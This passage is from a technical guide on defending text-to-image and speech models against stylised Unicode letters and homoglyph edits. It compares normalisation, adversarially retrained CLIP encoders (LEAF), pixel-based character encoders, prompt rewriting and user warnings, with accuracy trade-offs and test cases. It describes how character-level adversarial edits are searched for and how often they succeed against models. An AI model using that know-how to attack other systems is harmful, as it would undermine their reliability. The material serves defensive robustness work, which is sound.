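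Mathematical bold and circled letters each have 52 characters, counting capitals, and squared letters and regional indicators each have 26. Using one term for each of these 156 characters would require 20,096 prompts per step, 26 times as many as in the original experiment. Restyling one random word per prompt in a random family would take less computation and be closer to how people write.

The training prompts should also include real flag emoji among the ordinary prompts. Otherwise the loss doesn't penalise the encoder for forgetting what 🇨🇦 means while it learns that regional indicators are letters.

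In Qwen-Image, a stylised word can also have more vectors than the plain one, so a developer cannot directly match them one to one. The developer would have to match a summary of the vectors or train on the finished pictures. Normalisation avoids this problem.

### Training against unknown characters

Homoglyph unlearning covers only characters on a list. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a more general method, LEAF, which looks for damaging changes during training. Its aim is to minimise

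Σ max ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, f is the new one, S is a caption, and S′ is any version of S within a set number of character edits. In words, the new encoder should give even the worst altered caption nearly the same vector as the original encoder gave the plain one.

Trying every edit would take too long, so LEAF uses a quick search. It tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where the space does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. A batch of 128 captions takes about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for the thorough search the researchers used for testing.

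Training used 80,000 captions, with one edit per caption, and made 30 passes through the data. As in the earlier image tests, an edit could not create a new English word. Without this rule, an encoder learns to ignore the difference between words such as "bear" and "beer", which makes it worse at ordinary prompts. When the researchers dropped the rule, one CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% before the text training.

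The method made CLIP more resistant. On a test that sorts news articles by topic, the original ViT-L/14 version classified 44.7% correctly after the worst single edit the search could find. Retraining the text encoder raised this to 60.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered articles from 74.4% to 73.9% and on ImageNet from 76.4% to 73.4%.

#### When the gain is worth the loss

A search experiment with MS-COCO pictures lets us estimate when such a repair does more good than harm. The table gives the share of captions for which the correct picture ranked first, before and after retraining. The last column gives the share of altered captions at which the gains and losses cancel out, calculated as loss / (loss + gain).

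| CLIP version | Ordinary captions | Captions with two edits | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.11% → 48.71% | 30.66% → 40.22% | 4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.64% → 56.80% | 39.26% → 49.31% | 15% |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.64% → 55.98% | 37.51% → 48.71% | 29% |

If fewer than 29% of the captions contain such edits, the retrained ViT-g/14 does worse overall. The break-even share is probably higher for everyday errors, because the researchers searched specifically for damaging edits. But they also retrained the image encoder, which may account for some of the loss. Stylised letters appear in a small minority of prompts on most services, so even a small loss on ordinary text can outweigh the benefit of retraining.

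#### Results for generated pictures

The researchers also put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion XL without changing the drawing network. A chart of CLIP similarity shows that, for captions with one or more edits, the pictures matched the original captions clearly better than those from the standard encoders. The researchers include pictures for the first five MS-COCO captions with two edits each. Two of the five pictures made with the standard encoders had nothing in common with those from the plain captions, while all five made with the retrained encoders resembled them, though one had the wrong number of objects.

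These results are promising for typing errors. But a stylised "cat" changes three characters at once, and the published examples of damaging edits, such as "8hild", use keyboard characters. A model that resists "8hild" may still fail on regional indicators, so these need to be tested separately.

Tran and Rossetto (2025) provide independent evidence in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, though they did not test stylised letters. They compared seven CLIP models, including one retrained to withstand character changes, on 190 video-search queries. They altered each query and measured how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed. The retrained model was among the most stable, as was one that uses the language model Llama 3 as its text encoder. Both were still affected, and across the models even small edits to punctuation changed the results more than they should.

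### Models that read the shapes of letters

A model that receives pictures of letters could recognise a new style without any list or retraining. In the picture-based synthesiser that Arigala and colleagues built, Pixel-TTS, the program draws each character as a greyscale picture of 16 by 16 pixels. It puts the pictures in a row, with blank white ones as filler. A single layer then converts each picture x into a vector e of 512 numbers:

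e = Wx + b

Here x is the list of 256 pixel values, and W and b are numbers learned in training. If x′ is a look-alike of x, the difference between their vectors is W(x′ − x), so it depends only on the pixels that changed. If the font draws a Cyrillic а exactly like a Latin a, both get the same vector, and the rest of the model cannot distinguish them.

The high similarity between letters and their accented forms is hard to interpret because Arigala and colleagues give no figure for unrelated letters such as a and k. Most pictures are largely white background, which could make all the vectors similar. The improved word error rates are therefore better evidence that the design works than the similarity is.

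The design sacrifices little sound quality. In the listening test with 16 people, it scored 4.63 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for the text-based model. Its recordings were slightly less similar to the reference voice (0.579 versus 0.591 on the automatic measure). The larger drawback is that developers have to train a new synthesiser, because a system like CosyVoice 2 depends on a language model that already works with tokens.

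#### What the pictures do not solve

Homoglyphs still raised the model's word error rate to 34.88% when they replaced every letter that had one. Stylised letters add problems that follow from the design and that nobody appears to have tested:

- A white letter in a dark square is roughly the negative of the ordinary letter. In the formula, this reverses the sign of the letter's contribution, so its vector may be no closer to that of the plain letter than to any other.
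- A circle or square around a letter leaves fewer pixels for the letter itself.
- If the font lacks a character, the program may draw the same empty box for every letter, and the word is lost.
- The program draws characters one at a time, so C and A in regional indicators never form a flag. This helps with "cat", but a real flag becomes two letters.

A picture of a letter also doesn't show how the letter sounds. Arigala and colleagues trained a larger version on English, German, French and Dutch, then tested it on Portuguese. It got 39.86% of the words wrong, almost the same as the text-based model's 40.04%. This matters less for a stylised "cat", because the model only has to connect the stylised letters with ones whose sounds it has learned.

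#### The same idea in keyword spotting

*Pixel-KWS* applies the idea to software that detects a typed word in speech. It compares two models that differ only in how they represent characters, so it isolates the effect of the pictures well. The table shows the equal error rate on the harder and easier test sets, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Typed word | Character model, hard | Picture model, hard | Character model, easy | Picture model, easy |
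|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.55% | 9.57% | 0.43% | 0.41% |
| All possible homoglyphs | 40.85% | 20.81% | 25.68% | 2.65% |
| All possible digits | 36.01% | 31.65% | 13.13% | 9.31% |

The pictures did not reduce accuracy on ordinary words. They prevented most of the damage from homoglyphs but helped much less with digits. In this model, the vectors for homoglyphs had an average similarity of 0.785 to those of the letters they imitated, compared with about zero for pairs of different Latin letters.

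Sharper pictures made little difference to a small version of the model. Its error rate on the hard set was 12.28% with 8-by-8-pixel pictures, 12.10% with 16-by-16 and 12.25% with 24-by-24. Those tests used ordinary letters, though, and the extra pixels may help with a letter inside a circle.

### Encoders that help generators spell

Some recent image generators process text by character or byte. Their developers added this to help the generators spell words correctly inside pictures, not to handle stylised letters in prompts.

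LongCat-Image, from the Chinese company Meituan, uses Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the model splits text into single characters only when the text is in quotation marks, which indicate words to draw. In "Please draw me a 𝐜𝐚𝐭", the stylised word has no quotation marks, so it goes through the normal tokeniser. If a user put it in quotation marks, the generator would probably try to draw the letters.

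ByteDance's system for images and video, described in *Mamoda2.5* (2026), has an additional encoder, ByT5, which reads the UTF-8 bytes of the prompt directly. This avoids "unknown" tokens, but ByT5 still has to learn from examples which bytes stand for the same letter.

Neither design is evidence of resistance to stylised letters. A tester should treat these generators like any other.

### Rewriting the prompt

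A language model can also rephrase the text before the main system uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on sentiment classification with Qwen2.5-7B and the Emotion dataset. The model first rewrote each message, keeping its meaning and length, and then classified the rewritten version.

The defence made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. Without it, the highest success rate in the paper's chart is 95.90%, evidently for the light version of the paper's own method. With it, the more successful of that method's two versions still changed the answer for about 60% of the messages, while the three older methods succeeded on about a third or fewer.

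One likely reason is that the rewriting model also has to read the stylised letters, and the next component cannot detect its misreadings. LongCat-Image's built-in prompt rewriter is the same Qwen2.5-VL that serves as its text encoder, so the two could easily share a weakness. A different model would be a better choice for the rewriting.

Rewriting also changes prompts that had nothing wrong with them. In Tran and Rossetto's experiment, paraphrases and synonyms changed the search rankings far more than typing errors or punctuation did. An image generator might likewise draw a different scene from a paraphrased prompt. Paraphrasing is unacceptable for speech, because the listener should hear the author's words.

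The operator can avoid most of this harm with a narrower instruction that asks the model to replace decorated letters with ordinary ones and copy everything else exactly. A simple program then checks that every word already in plain letters is unchanged, and discards the copy if it is not. This method could handle styles that are missing from the mapping table, but it requires an extra model call. The operator can limit these calls to prompts that still contain unusual characters after normalisation.

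### Warning the user

Struppek and colleagues suggest that a service could scan prompts for characters from other scripts and either block the request or inform the user. Blocking is a poor choice when the problem is reliability, because the user did nothing wrong. A message such as "We read this as 'cat'. Is that right?" lets the user correct a mistake before the service generates the picture.

Warnings are most useful where the code points do not determine what the user saw, as with unseparated C-A-T on different devices. They should not appear for every name in Cyrillic or Greek, since people soon ignore a warning that is usually wrong. When another program calls a synthesiser automatically, there is no user to ask, so the synthesiser can return the cleaned text with the audio and let the calling program decide.

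### The order in which to try repairs

It makes sense to start with repairs that are cheap and easy to undo:

1. Print the text that reaches the tokeniser, in case an existing clean-up step deletes the letters or replaces them with their names. If so, correct that step first.
2. Apply NFKC to runs of stylised letters.
3. Add the mapping for white letters in dark shapes, small capitals and regional indicators, with the exceptions for flags and single symbols.
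4. Show the user the cleaned word where the intended reading is uncertain.
5. Send prompts that still contain unusual characters to a language model that only copies and converts.
6. Retrain the text encoder if important styles still fail, or if typing errors are a problem too.
7. Consider a picture-based model only when building a new system.

Most operators can stop after the fourth step. Someone who uses a commercial generator through its website can do the second and third steps before pasting the prompt.

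### Testing for harm to ordinary prompts

Normalisation changes only text, so it is easy to retest without generating images or speech. For each stylised prompt, the tester checks that the cleaned version is identical to the plain one, apart from intended differences in capitals.

The same method reveals harm. The tester runs a large collection of real prompts through the clean-up and lists those that changed. The rest are safe by definition. If people read 300 randomly chosen prompts from the list and find no damage, the 95% interval for the share of damaged prompts on the list runs from 0% to 1.2%. Rare cases need their own examples:

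| Text | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A mug with 🇨🇦 on it | The flag stays |
| 🇨🇦🇺🇸 side by side | Both flags stay |
| A street with a 🅿 sign | The symbol stays |
| 10² metres | The 2 stays raised |
| 2½ cups of flour | The fraction stays separate from the 2 |
| Москва, Αθήνα | No letter changes |
| A poster with "𝐂𝐀𝐓" on it | Whatever the operator decided about lettering |

A retrained encoder is harder to check, because it can change the output for every prompt. The tester should generate pictures from plain prompts with the old and new encoders, using the same seeds, and have people judge them without knowing which encoder made each one. The McNemar test applies here too, but a non-significant result does not prove that the encoder is harmless, so the tester should decide in advance how much harm is acceptable. To show that fewer than about 2% of previously correct prompts now fail, the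 tester needs at least 183 different prompts with no new failures.

These prompts should include pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "bear" and "beer" or "cat" and "car", because an encoder trained to ignore small changes may confuse them. They should also include real flags and names in other scripts. The equivalent check for a retrained synthesiser is to compare its word error rate on plain sentences before and after retraining, and to use listeners to test words with similar spellings.
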